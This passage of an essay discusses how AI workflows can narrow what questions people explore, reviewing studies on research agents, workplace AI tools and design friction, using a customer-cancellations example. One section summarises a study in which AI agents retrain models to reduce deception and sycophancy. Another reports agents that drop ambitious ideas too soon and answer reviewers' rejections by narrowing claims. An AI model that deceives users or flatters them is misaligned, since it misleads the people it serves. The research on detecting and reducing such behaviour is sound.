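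The rule also treats each case separately, which understates the value of a question when many cases have the same cause. In June, a single billing fault caused 100 of the 400 cancellations. A random sample of ten messages would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from a customer who had paid twice, so the company would not need to pay for an open look at all 400.

### Exploration and exploitation

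Companies have the same trouble valuing many other kinds of search. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, which includes experimentation, play and discovery, from exploitation, which includes refinement, efficiency and execution. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same time and money. If it only explores, it ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little competence, and if it only exploits, it can become very good at an inferior way of working.

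The benefits of exploration tend to be less certain, come later, and appear further from the person who did the work. An analyst who sorts 400 messages has a finished report to show her manager that afternoon. If she asks why complaints about price have doubled, she will usually find nothing important. When she does find a fault, the benefit comes months later as customers who did not leave, and it may appear in another department's figures. *The myopia of learning* (March and Levinthal, 1993) describes a general tendency to overlook distant times, distant places and failures. *Overcoming The Modern Strategy Challenge* (Martin, 2021) adds that, by most standard measures, an hour or a dollar spent on exploitation looks better when it is spent than one spent on exploration.

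This advantage also grows over time, because people get better at what they practise, get more out of it, and so do more of it. If the monthly report takes less time every year, an afternoon spent looking through the billing records seems harder and harder to justify by comparison.

March used a computer simulation to show how shared beliefs can stop improving. An organisation of 50 people has a common set of beliefs, its "code", on 30 questions with two possible answers each. In each round, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code takes on beliefs from people who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, even where it is wrong. The organisation ended up knowing more when people learned slowly from the code, because the code could improve only by learning from people who disagreed with it.

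The list of six reasons for cancelling is a code of this kind. If new analysts adopt it in their first week, nobody doubts it long enough to suggest a seventh reason. But unlike March's simulated people, who never learn from the world directly, an analyst who reads the messages might notice a gap in the list, however well she has learned it. March's simulation can also update the code from the beliefs of the people who are right most often, and few companies know who those people are.

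### Benefits that go to other people

A company may explore too little even when it knows all the numbers in the break-even rule. Suppose the analyst traces the double charges to payment software that hundreds of other companies use. They all benefit when the supplier fixes it, but only her employer paid for the investigation. If every $5,000 the company saves also saves the others $5,000 in total, the break-even share is 0.9% for society but still 1.8% for the company. If the actual share is 1.3%, it makes financial sense for the company to leave the question alone, even though society would gain from pursuing it.

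*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem in science. In the model, questions lie along a line and their answers follow a random path, so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. The farther a question is from a known answer, the harder its answer is to guess. Answering a question right next to a known answer therefore adds little, but answering one very far away leaves a wide gap between them where guesses are still poor.

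Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, works through a version in which research costs nothing. The value of a discovery at distance d beyond the edge of existing knowledge is

d − d²/(6q)

where q is the most uncertainty at which it is still worth acting on a guess. The formula holds for distances up to 4q. If q is 1, a discovery at distance 1 is worth 0.83, one at distance 3 is worth 1.5, and one at distance 4 is worth 1.33. The best question is therefore some way out, but not as far out as possible.

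In Carnehl and Schneider's full model, an answer costs more to find when researchers have less idea what it will be. Researchers therefore prefer familiar topics, and they have no reason to count the benefit to later researchers, so they choose questions that are too narrow. A funder can sometimes do better by paying for a moonshot, a question much further from existing knowledge than researchers would choose, because later researchers then fill in the gap. This works only if society is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high. Gans finds no case for moonshots in the version without research costs.

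The model fits an office less well than it fits a university, because most of what the cancellations analyst could discover is useful mainly to her employer, which therefore has good reason to pay for it. The model fits better within the company if the analyst's department pays for her time and the billing department benefits.

Employers also lose some of the benefit when people leave. An analyst who spends two years on open-ended investigations may become better at framing problems, and she takes that skill to her next job. Her first employer therefore has less reason to pay for the training, unless she accepts lower wages in return. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 model by Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can harm long-term growth, because beginners no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts.

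Their own model applies this concern to a whole community. It distinguishes general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge of one person's situation. People who work out their own problems usually add a little to both. For example, an analyst who investigates one customer's bill also learns how the billing system goes wrong, and her colleagues can use that. If an AI system tells her what to do about this customer, she saves effort and decides better, but she stops adding to general knowledge, which mostly hurts other people.

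In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though everyone still receives accurate personal advice. This "knowledge collapse" happens only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply when they need it less. Better advice can leave people worse off in the long run, but better ways of pooling what people learn always help. As one remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning.

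The model shows that collapse is possible but not how likely it is. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how sharply people would cut their effort. It also argues that the remedy is politically infeasible, and objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this objection in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge. In that version, general knowledge can still collapse to a lower level, though not to zero, as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations, and therefore older people who could teach younger ones.

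### AI and the range of topics in science

Science is a good place to look for narrowing, because researchers publish the questions they work on. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957.

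Another program gave each paper a position in 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. The researchers took random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often. Scientists still had good personal reasons to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations.

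Hao and colleagues claim in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, not a fall over time. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science as a whole may cover more topics than before. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Most of the AI methods in the data predate LLMs, although the researchers report similar patterns in the first years of generative AI.

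They suspect that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. If so, AI that supplies missing data might have the opposite effect, and *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) gives an example. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development has not shifted in the same way so far. Because the structures became available almost overnight, AI is a more convincing cause here than in the comparison of AI papers with other papers.

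The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. In the model in Gans's *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, scientists ignore one kind of AI while it is weak. They choose less novel questions to suit it once it is moderately good, and become more ambitious only when it is very good.

Similarly, a workflow that reads only customers' messages keeps the cancellations analyst's attention on them, while a tool that makes the billing records easy to read might lead her to look at those too.

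### AI's results on set problems

Defenders of AI workflows can also reply that AI will do the exploring itself. AI has become very good at answering hard questions, and in mathematics it has made major advances on open problems. But Cohen, in the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, notes that people had already posed those problems, a great many of which came from one mathematician, Paul Erdős. Cohen likens such work to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the solving of puzzles within a field's existing framework.

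These advances are still evidence that AI can explore when the goal is fixed, because to solve a hard open problem, a model has to decide which smaller questions to ask.

Research on AI safety provides similar evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about half an hour, checked the new model's scores on several tests and tried again. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

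The researchers collected 30 competing ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, which the people could not do, and because the winning method was the best of roughly 150. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests they needed little help choosing a direction.

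The agents still needed somebody to choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests and agents look for methods that score well. Agents that tried a wider variety of methods did not score higher, which makes sense when every attempt gets an immediate score. In the cancellations example, similar agents might find a much better way to sort messages into the six reasons without anyone having asked them whether six reasons were enough.

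### AI's results on open questions

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) write in *AI in Science* that AI tools for generating scientific questions have had "subtler" effects than tools for design. Two case studies show what can go wrong when agents work without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference.

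The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on their most ambitious ideas too soon, after testing them on small or hand-picked datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the step from a few failed tests to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap".

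The agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft, and AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Similarly, the auditors in Asare and Wright's study who suspected fraud did not plan better tests.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, but both companies have released stronger models since. People also gave the agents their research questions, so the studies tested whether AI can explore a question, not whether it can find one worth asking.

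*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to the second ability, judging which research is worth doing. Experienced AI safety researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and rated the proposals again. This produced 92 pairs of proposals in which one had a clearly higher rating. Ratings from other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

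With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The test also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals addressed the same question, models focused too much on how well each one answered it. A model that judges this way would probably approve misframed work such as June's cancellations report, which answers its set question very well.

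### More ideas than anyone can test

Some people already have more questions than they can handle. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that AI safety has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. AI agents could add even more questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

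If people lack the capacity to test their hypotheses, asking fewer questions may do them little harm. But a hypothesis is usually a possible answer to a question that someone has already accepted. A scientist with 200 untested hypotheses about which molecule blocks a protein may never have asked whether that protein causes the disease they are studying. Google DeepMind also drew on conversations with ten of its own researchers and engineers, who have reason to expect a lot from AI.

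People can also overlook unusual ideas in a long list. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who have too many ideas to evaluate use rules of thumb that work against novel ones, and that fluent AI writing makes weak ideas look better. Suppose a model lists forty possible reasons why complaints about price doubled, and the analyst has time to check three. Including a billing fault on the list helps only if she chooses to check it. In the INSEAD trial, students who used an LLM from the start listed more options but had less strategic focus.

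Testing is often much cheaper in an office than in a laboratory, though. An agent with access to the billing records could find out within minutes whether customers had paid twice, and might check most of the forty explanations in an afternoon. If told to look beyond the six reasons, the agent could both ask the missing question and answer it. A company would then need many more misframed cases to justify paying an analyst to investigate every cancellation.

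Some causes leave no trace in a company's records. Customers might be leaving, for example, because several firms now share one subscription, or because the job they bought the product for no longer exists. To find out, somebody may have to call them, and must first decide that the question is worth a week of calls.

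## Designing work tools that leave room for exploration

People have to think of a question before they can decide whether it is worth the time to investigate. Designers have tried to encourage this by adding forms to fill in before an AI system writes anything, questions to answer before accepting its work, and short criticisms of its suggestions. Employers have tried rules and training. These approaches differ in who sets the question, what the user has to think about, and how much time and patience they require. Most of them help people pursue a question that someone else has already set. Much of the research comes from Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, although several of the results are unfavorable to the designs.

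### Panels that ask for goals before a draft

Viktor Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the most thorough test of such a form, in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. A metacognitive scaffold is a support that prompts people to think about their own thinking, for example by working out what they are trying to achieve.

In the experiment, 297 workers in the United States each wrote two briefs with the model GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a consulting client on how to introduce hybrid work. Everyone had a chat window next to an editable document. For the first brief only, 153 randomly chosen participants also had two panels to work through before the model wrote a draft:

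1. **Goals.** The first panel had fields for the message, the intended reader, the effect the brief should have on that reader, the main objective and the scope.
2. **Sub-tasks.** The second offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider.

The model generated the options from each participant's own request, and participants could change them. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

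| Measure | Panels for first brief | No panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load, first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Mental load, second brief (1–10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts, second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |
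| Recalled the topic of the second brief three days later | 54% | 38% |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations. The same people then wrote a second brief without the panels, and still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the panel group's first briefs and 58% of its second briefs beat the control group's average. However, both gaps were less than a tenth of a point on the judge's four-point scale.

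The judge was another AI model, GPT-5.4. It initially gave higher scores to briefs with more headings, and people with the panels tended to use more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting and had every brief scored again. Human raters also scored 107 of the briefs and found a much larger advantage, about 0.44 points on each task, with the biggest gains in feasibility. This makes it unlikely that the benefit was an artifact of using an AI judge. However, the human raters saw the headings, and their scores agreed only moderately with the judge's.

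Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they had more freedom to choose their analyses after seeing the data. The recall results are the least certain. Only 159 people returned for that test, and the plausible effect ranges from small to very large, although similar shares of both groups came back. The test was also easy, since naming the topic of either brief earned credit for both tasks. Even so, fewer than half of the control participants who returned could recall a topic. People who forget within three days what they wrote about may not notice when June's report differs from May's.

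The panels let participants decide whom to persuade and of what, but the researchers had already set the question. A participant who thought the city's real problem was low pay had no obvious place to say so. On the second brief, the clearest gain in the AI judge's scores was for how well people explained the brief's context and purpose, which is close to framing the question. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

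These gains required more time and patience from users. They rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. Some disliked having to specify everything at the start, and one wanted to refine those choices later. This fits Donald Schön's view that designers keep reframing a problem as they work on it.

Eleven extra minutes per brief would add up in an office. But the second brief took no longer and was still better, so an employer might use the panels as a short exercise and then remove them. However, the panel group wrote both briefs in the same session, and nobody has tested whether the benefit lasts until the following week.

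### Questions to answer before accepting a plan

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in batches. Even making people consider suggestions one at a time would add some friction to these tools.

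Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans, the lists of steps that many tools now show their users. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted fault, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The experiment is unusually relevant to misframed cases because the draft always followed the plan, so checking only whether the two matched would not have revealed the fault.

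After a first look, participants did one of four things:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a short list or in their own words.
- **What if (50 people):** they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
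- **Neither (60 people):** they clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group accepted the smallest share of faulty outputs and the what-if group the largest, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed detectably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". It did work better than the what-if question, but the evidence doesn't establish that it worked better than no question.

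A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of accurate feedback. It also implies that people judged faulty outputs more accurately than sound ones, while the raw figures show the reverse. The analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers, in which case it would support the assumptions question.

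The forcing functions did not detectably increase the tasks' overall mental load. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did not detectably reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, both questions led participants to return to source material they had skipped. One participant, who had felt unsure where to start checking, noticed that the plan seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Another found that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

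Suppose the cancellations workflow showed its plan, and one step read "assign each message one of six reasons". If asked what this step assumes, the analyst might answer that every customer leaves for one of those six reasons, and that answer could change her task. She would probably think about wrongly sorted messages if asked what would happen if the step failed, but those were not the problem in June. A question about assumptions therefore seems better suited to cases where the task is framed wrongly, though the experiment leaves its benefit uncertain.

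### Criticism next to the suggestion

A provocation is a short criticism that appears beside an AI suggestion. The essay *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argued for AI that critiques people's work. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) described a prototype for making shortlists from a spreadsheet. The user enters an objective, the AI suggests criteria for ranking the rows, and a provocation points out possible biases or oversights in each criterion. For example, a recruiter given the criterion "years of continuous experience" might also read that it penalises people who took time off to raise children.

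In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people make shortlists with or without such notes. Each note read like a plain factual warning of at most two sentences. The notes could prompt people to think critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people responded depended on how urgent and important the task was, their expertise, whether they could act on the note, and whether they felt responsible for the result.

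The study was small and focused mainly on people's experience, so it is weak evidence that provocations lead to better shortlists. A two-sentence provocation takes a few seconds to read and doesn't block the user's next step, which makes it easy to ignore. Provocations also don't prompt users to question the objective. A recruiter might learn from one that a criterion is unfair, but not that the company could solve its problem without hiring anyone.

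The notes may not need to be clever. Drosos and colleagues cite work by Salomon in which software periodically prompted students with the question "what kind of image have I created from the text?" Their reading comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. The question was fixed, like a checklist item, but students had to think about the particular text to answer it.

*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier and Forlizzi, 2026) favours criticism that fits the subject and adapts to the user's expertise. It draws on the designers' reflections on two prototypes they built, one for interpreting art and one for privacy in AI products, rather than on a controlled comparison. The advice is still sensible, because an analyst who reads a generic prompt like "consider possible biases" every month will soon stop noticing it.

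A tool can also ask for the user's own reasoning first. Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) describes a study in which 21 people made investment decisions with two tools. One recommended investments, while the other asked people to explain their reasoning and then commented on it. The second tool encouraged deeper reflection, but its comments often echoed what people had already written, which could reinforce their biases. The recommendations felt less connected to people's own thinking, yet they introduced options people might not have considered. Writing down their view first may keep people from anchoring on the AI's framing, but they may anchor on their own instead.

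A tool can also encourage reflection while discouraging exploration. In a study with 15 knowledge workers, Microsoft Research tested two ways of keeping meetings focused: a live chart of how the conversation related to the meeting's goals, and a question about whether the discussion still matched them. The question did more to make groups act, for instance by changing the agenda, but it could interrupt them. Both tools measure the conversation against the meeting's original goals. If someone in a meeting about discount offers mentions a strange bill, a tool like this might treat the remark as a digression even if it would be useful to pursue.

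### When the AI asks the question

An LLM can also ask exploratory questions itself. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) examines the assistant's questions in four public collections of conversations. Some keep the conversation going ("Would you like me to continue?") or help finish the task ("What format should I use?"). Others invite the user to look at causes, alternatives or assumptions ("What assumptions are you making?"). The paper calls these curiosity-oriented, a term that describes the question and not any feeling in the model.

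Curiosity-oriented questions made up only 17–28% of the total. Among them, questions prompting users to reflect on their assumptions or consider another person's view were especially rare. Many of the conversations involved older models, so such questions may be more common with current ones.

In the three collections of real conversations with LLMs, users' next message was about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to express curiosity after a curiosity-oriented question than after other questions from similar models on similar topics. An LLM did the labelling, and human checkers mostly agreed with its labels.

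This is only an association. A person who is already curious may write messages that lead a model to ask such a question. People also give more reasons when they answer "What assumptions are you making?" than when they answer "Would you like me to continue?", whether or not they have become more curious. A separate analysis that followed users for five messages found no clear lasting effect. Users expressed less curiosity than the comparison group in the first three messages, about as much in the fourth, and slightly more in the fifth.

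Borah and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare three replies to the same message: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. They most often preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice, creative help or help framing research, and less open when it asked for an explanation.

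The researchers counted a question as useful if raters mostly agreed that it aroused curiosity, that a follow-up was appropriate, and that it was neither annoying nor unsafe. Of 93 curiosity-oriented questions, 18 met this standard, 39 clearly failed it, and the ratings for the rest were unclear. A model that asked such questions constantly would therefore irritate its users more often than it helped them. In the cancellations workflow, "Complaints about price doubled, but the price didn't change. Should I check the bills?" would be an excellent question in June, but similar questions would mostly be a nuisance in the other eleven months, so the workflow should ask only when there is a reason to in the figures.

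### A rule and a training session at Gap

Employers can leave the tool as it is and change how people use it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule and a form of training with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who all had access to Microsoft's Copilot. The employees worked in 194 pairs, with half the pairs randomly assigned to each of two versions of the day.

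In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to follow a joint procedure:

1. Meet by video call.
2. Talk through the plan while software produced a transcript.
3. Have Copilot draft the plan from the transcript.

Pairs assigned to the procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. They were also less likely to finish a plan (71 of 97, compared with 93 of 97).

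All the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the procedure from anything else that differed between the sessions. Farach and colleagues calculate that ordinary afternoon tiredness would need to be about three times as strong as the largest effects in earlier research to explain the whole gap. But the calculation doesn't rule out slow software or tired organisers as causes.

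Most people also failed to follow the procedure. Of the 165 afternoon participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the procedure. The low scores are therefore better evidence of what happens when people are ordered to follow a procedure than of what happens when they follow it. An employer may care more about the effect of the order, since staff meetings also suffer from broken links and late colleagues. Pairs who followed the procedure still scored lower than the morning pairs, but there were only 22 of them, and they may have differed from the rest.

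The AI model that graded the plans tended to give longer ones higher scores, and morning pairs wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for afternoon pairs. Adjusting for length reduces the gap in scores from about 5 points to 3.3, which is still large.

In the second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about privacy, job losses and AI's energy use. Beforehand, the morning group had a standard lesson on Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised refining its answers over several rounds.

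The planned comparison found no detectable difference, with averages of 18.1 out of 20 for the "thought partner" group and 17.3 for the other. However, 68% of all responses received full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers then compared the share of responses with full marks and found a statistically significant difference, with 77% in the "thought partner" group and 62% in the other.

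This result is fragile because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the scores, and many people had gone home or not submitted anything. Only 87 of the 194 people in the afternoon group handed in a response, compared with 123 of 194 in the morning group. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the afternoon group and 39% of the morning group received full marks. The training may have helped those who finished, or people who would have scored badly may have been more likely to leave.

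Neither task gave people much reason to question it. A pair who concluded that their department had no good use for AI would probably have lost marks, because the rubric awarded up to six points for opportunities to use it.

### Who becomes more creative with AI

A field experiment at a technology consulting firm in China suggests that users' own habits matter. *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Shuhua Sun and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of the 250 employees access to ChatGPT for about a week. Supervisors, who didn't know which employees had access, rated each person's creativity. Outside evaluators rated employees' suggestions for protecting staff privacy in a digital office.

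On average, employees with ChatGPT received higher creativity ratings from their supervisors, and evaluators found their suggestions more novel. Most of the benefit went to people who said they planned their work, monitored their progress and changed approach when something wasn't working. People who reported doing little of this did not clearly benefit. The researchers think the first group knew better what help they needed, and used the tool to fill gaps in their knowledge or free up time for harder problems.

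The researchers assigned access to ChatGPT at random, but they could not assign thinking habits. People who monitor their own work may also be more experienced or more interested in their jobs, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching these habits would make AI more useful. It also relied on employees to describe their habits accurately. Dolan writes that short exercises can teach such skills, and the panels in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment could be one way to teach them. But that experiment could not show whether panels help weak planners catch up or help everyone equally.

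For the cancellations workflow, this means giving the analyst a chatbot may not be enough. She will probably use it well if she already asks herself what she doesn't understand. Otherwise, the workflow may have to prompt her to ask.

### The cancellations workflow, redesigned

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that older software let users see more of the reasoning. Spreadsheets, for example, showed their assumptions in formulas, while a chatbot merges the steps into one answer. The company could put a few visible steps back into the cancellations workflow without asking anyone to sort 400 messages by hand.

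| Change | What the analyst does | What she finds in June | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess first | Writes down how many cancellations she expects for each reason | 190 under "price", when she expected about 90 | 5 minutes a month |
| "Other" category | Reads the messages that fit none of the six reasons if there are more than 20 | About 40 messages, most about double charges | 20 minutes when triggered |
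| Open sample | Reads ten random messages alongside the customers' bills | Two or three customers who paid $100 for a $50 service | 30 minutes a month |
| A way to change the question | Pauses the offers and proposes a new task | The task becomes refunding customers | As needed |

The analyst makes her guess before she opens the report, because people given enough time seem to do better if they start without AI. A number works better than an opinion. If she writes "customers find us expensive", the report will seem to confirm it, much as the investment tool echoed its users' reasoning. But if she writes "90" and the report shows 190, she has to explain the difference. The form shouldn't suggest last month's figure, or she will just accept it.

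To add an "other" category, the builder has to let the model reply that none of the six reasons fits and make the workflow hold back the offer for those messages. The category also needs a trigger for review, because otherwise nobody will look at the messages in it. Suppose it receives nine messages in a normal month, and a third of the 100 double-charged customers clearly mention paying twice. June's total would be about 42, well above the limit of 20. However, customers who wrote only that the bill was absurd would still go under "price", and a fault that affected ten people might never trigger a review.

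**An open sample.** The analyst reads ten messages without seeing the labels and asks what happened to each customer, instead of checking 40 labels against their definitions. The workflow picks the messages at random, since she might otherwise choose ones that fit her expectations. She also needs the bills, because some customers won't mention the double charge. Ten messages are enough to expose a fault as common as June's. If a fault affected only 5% of the customers who cancelled, ten messages would have about a 40% chance of including an affected customer. Thirty would raise the chance to about 79% but take an hour and a half.

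**A way to change the question.** The other changes achieve little unless the analyst can act on what she finds. She needs permission to pause the offers without asking first, since a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. She also needs a named person who can change the workflow and must answer her within a few days. In June, that person would send the affected accounts to the billing team and replace "offer a discount" with "refund the customer". Every few months, they could ask what decision the report is for, and stop producing it if they can't think of one.

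In an ordinary month, the guess and the sample take 35 minutes, which costs $35 at $60 an hour. If one month in twelve is misframed and the loss is $30,000, as before, the extra work pays for itself if it raises the chance of noticing the misframing by at least 1.4 percentage points.

Nobody has tested this combination. The evidence for the separate parts is mixed, and the parts overlap, so the open sample might account for nearly all of any benefit. A company with many analysts could test this by giving each group a different change and comparing how many people in each group notice a planted fault.

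### Disliked, skipped or done by rote

People tend to dislike friction. Kewenig and colleagues' participants found the AI less helpful when it came with panels, and most of Borah and colleagues' participants preferred a direct answer. The people with the panels still wrote better briefs, so dislike is a poor guide to whether a design works. But many people will turn off a design they dislike if it is optional, and they may be right to. A freelancer who earns the same fee for a slightly better brief has little reason to spend eleven more minutes on it.

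Making a step compulsory doesn't guarantee that people will do it. Most of Gap's afternoon participants didn't or couldn't follow the procedure they were given. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, 40% of participants copied much of the task's wording as their prompt for the second brief, including 37% of those who had just used the panels, even though the best five briefs on each task would earn a £20 bonus. Among prompts that people wrote themselves, the panel group's still scored higher, at about 23 out of 39 compared with 20. The panels therefore seem to have helped people who were willing to specify what they wanted, while a large minority relied on the model to infer it.

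Time pressure makes skipping more likely. An analyst who runs 20 workflows would need almost 12 hours a month to make a guess and read an open sample for each. If her manager still expects the reports at the old speed, she will fill in the form without reading the messages. The company would do better to require this only for the few workflows where a missed problem is expensive, and to reduce her other work so she has time for it.

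The hardest problem is that any fixed step can turn into another script. After a year, the analyst may type "90" without thinking and skim ten messages while on the phone. The company could be worse off than before, because her manager sees a completed guess and a signed sample and stops worrying. Drosos and colleagues cite research that found a similar risk in a chatbot for assessing the possible harms of research. The chatbot could help researchers write more critical impact statements, but also give them a false sense of having been diligent.

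Reviewing an open sample is harder to do by rote than completing a checklist, because the messages and bills change every month. Rotating the job would also help, since someone from billing would notice different things from someone in customer support, and neither would have spent years working with the six reasons. The company could also plant an invented problem in the data a few times a year and see whether anyone reports it. This would show whether people are still looking for problems, which a completed form can't show. The planted problems would have to vary, though, or the analyst would learn to check only for double charges.
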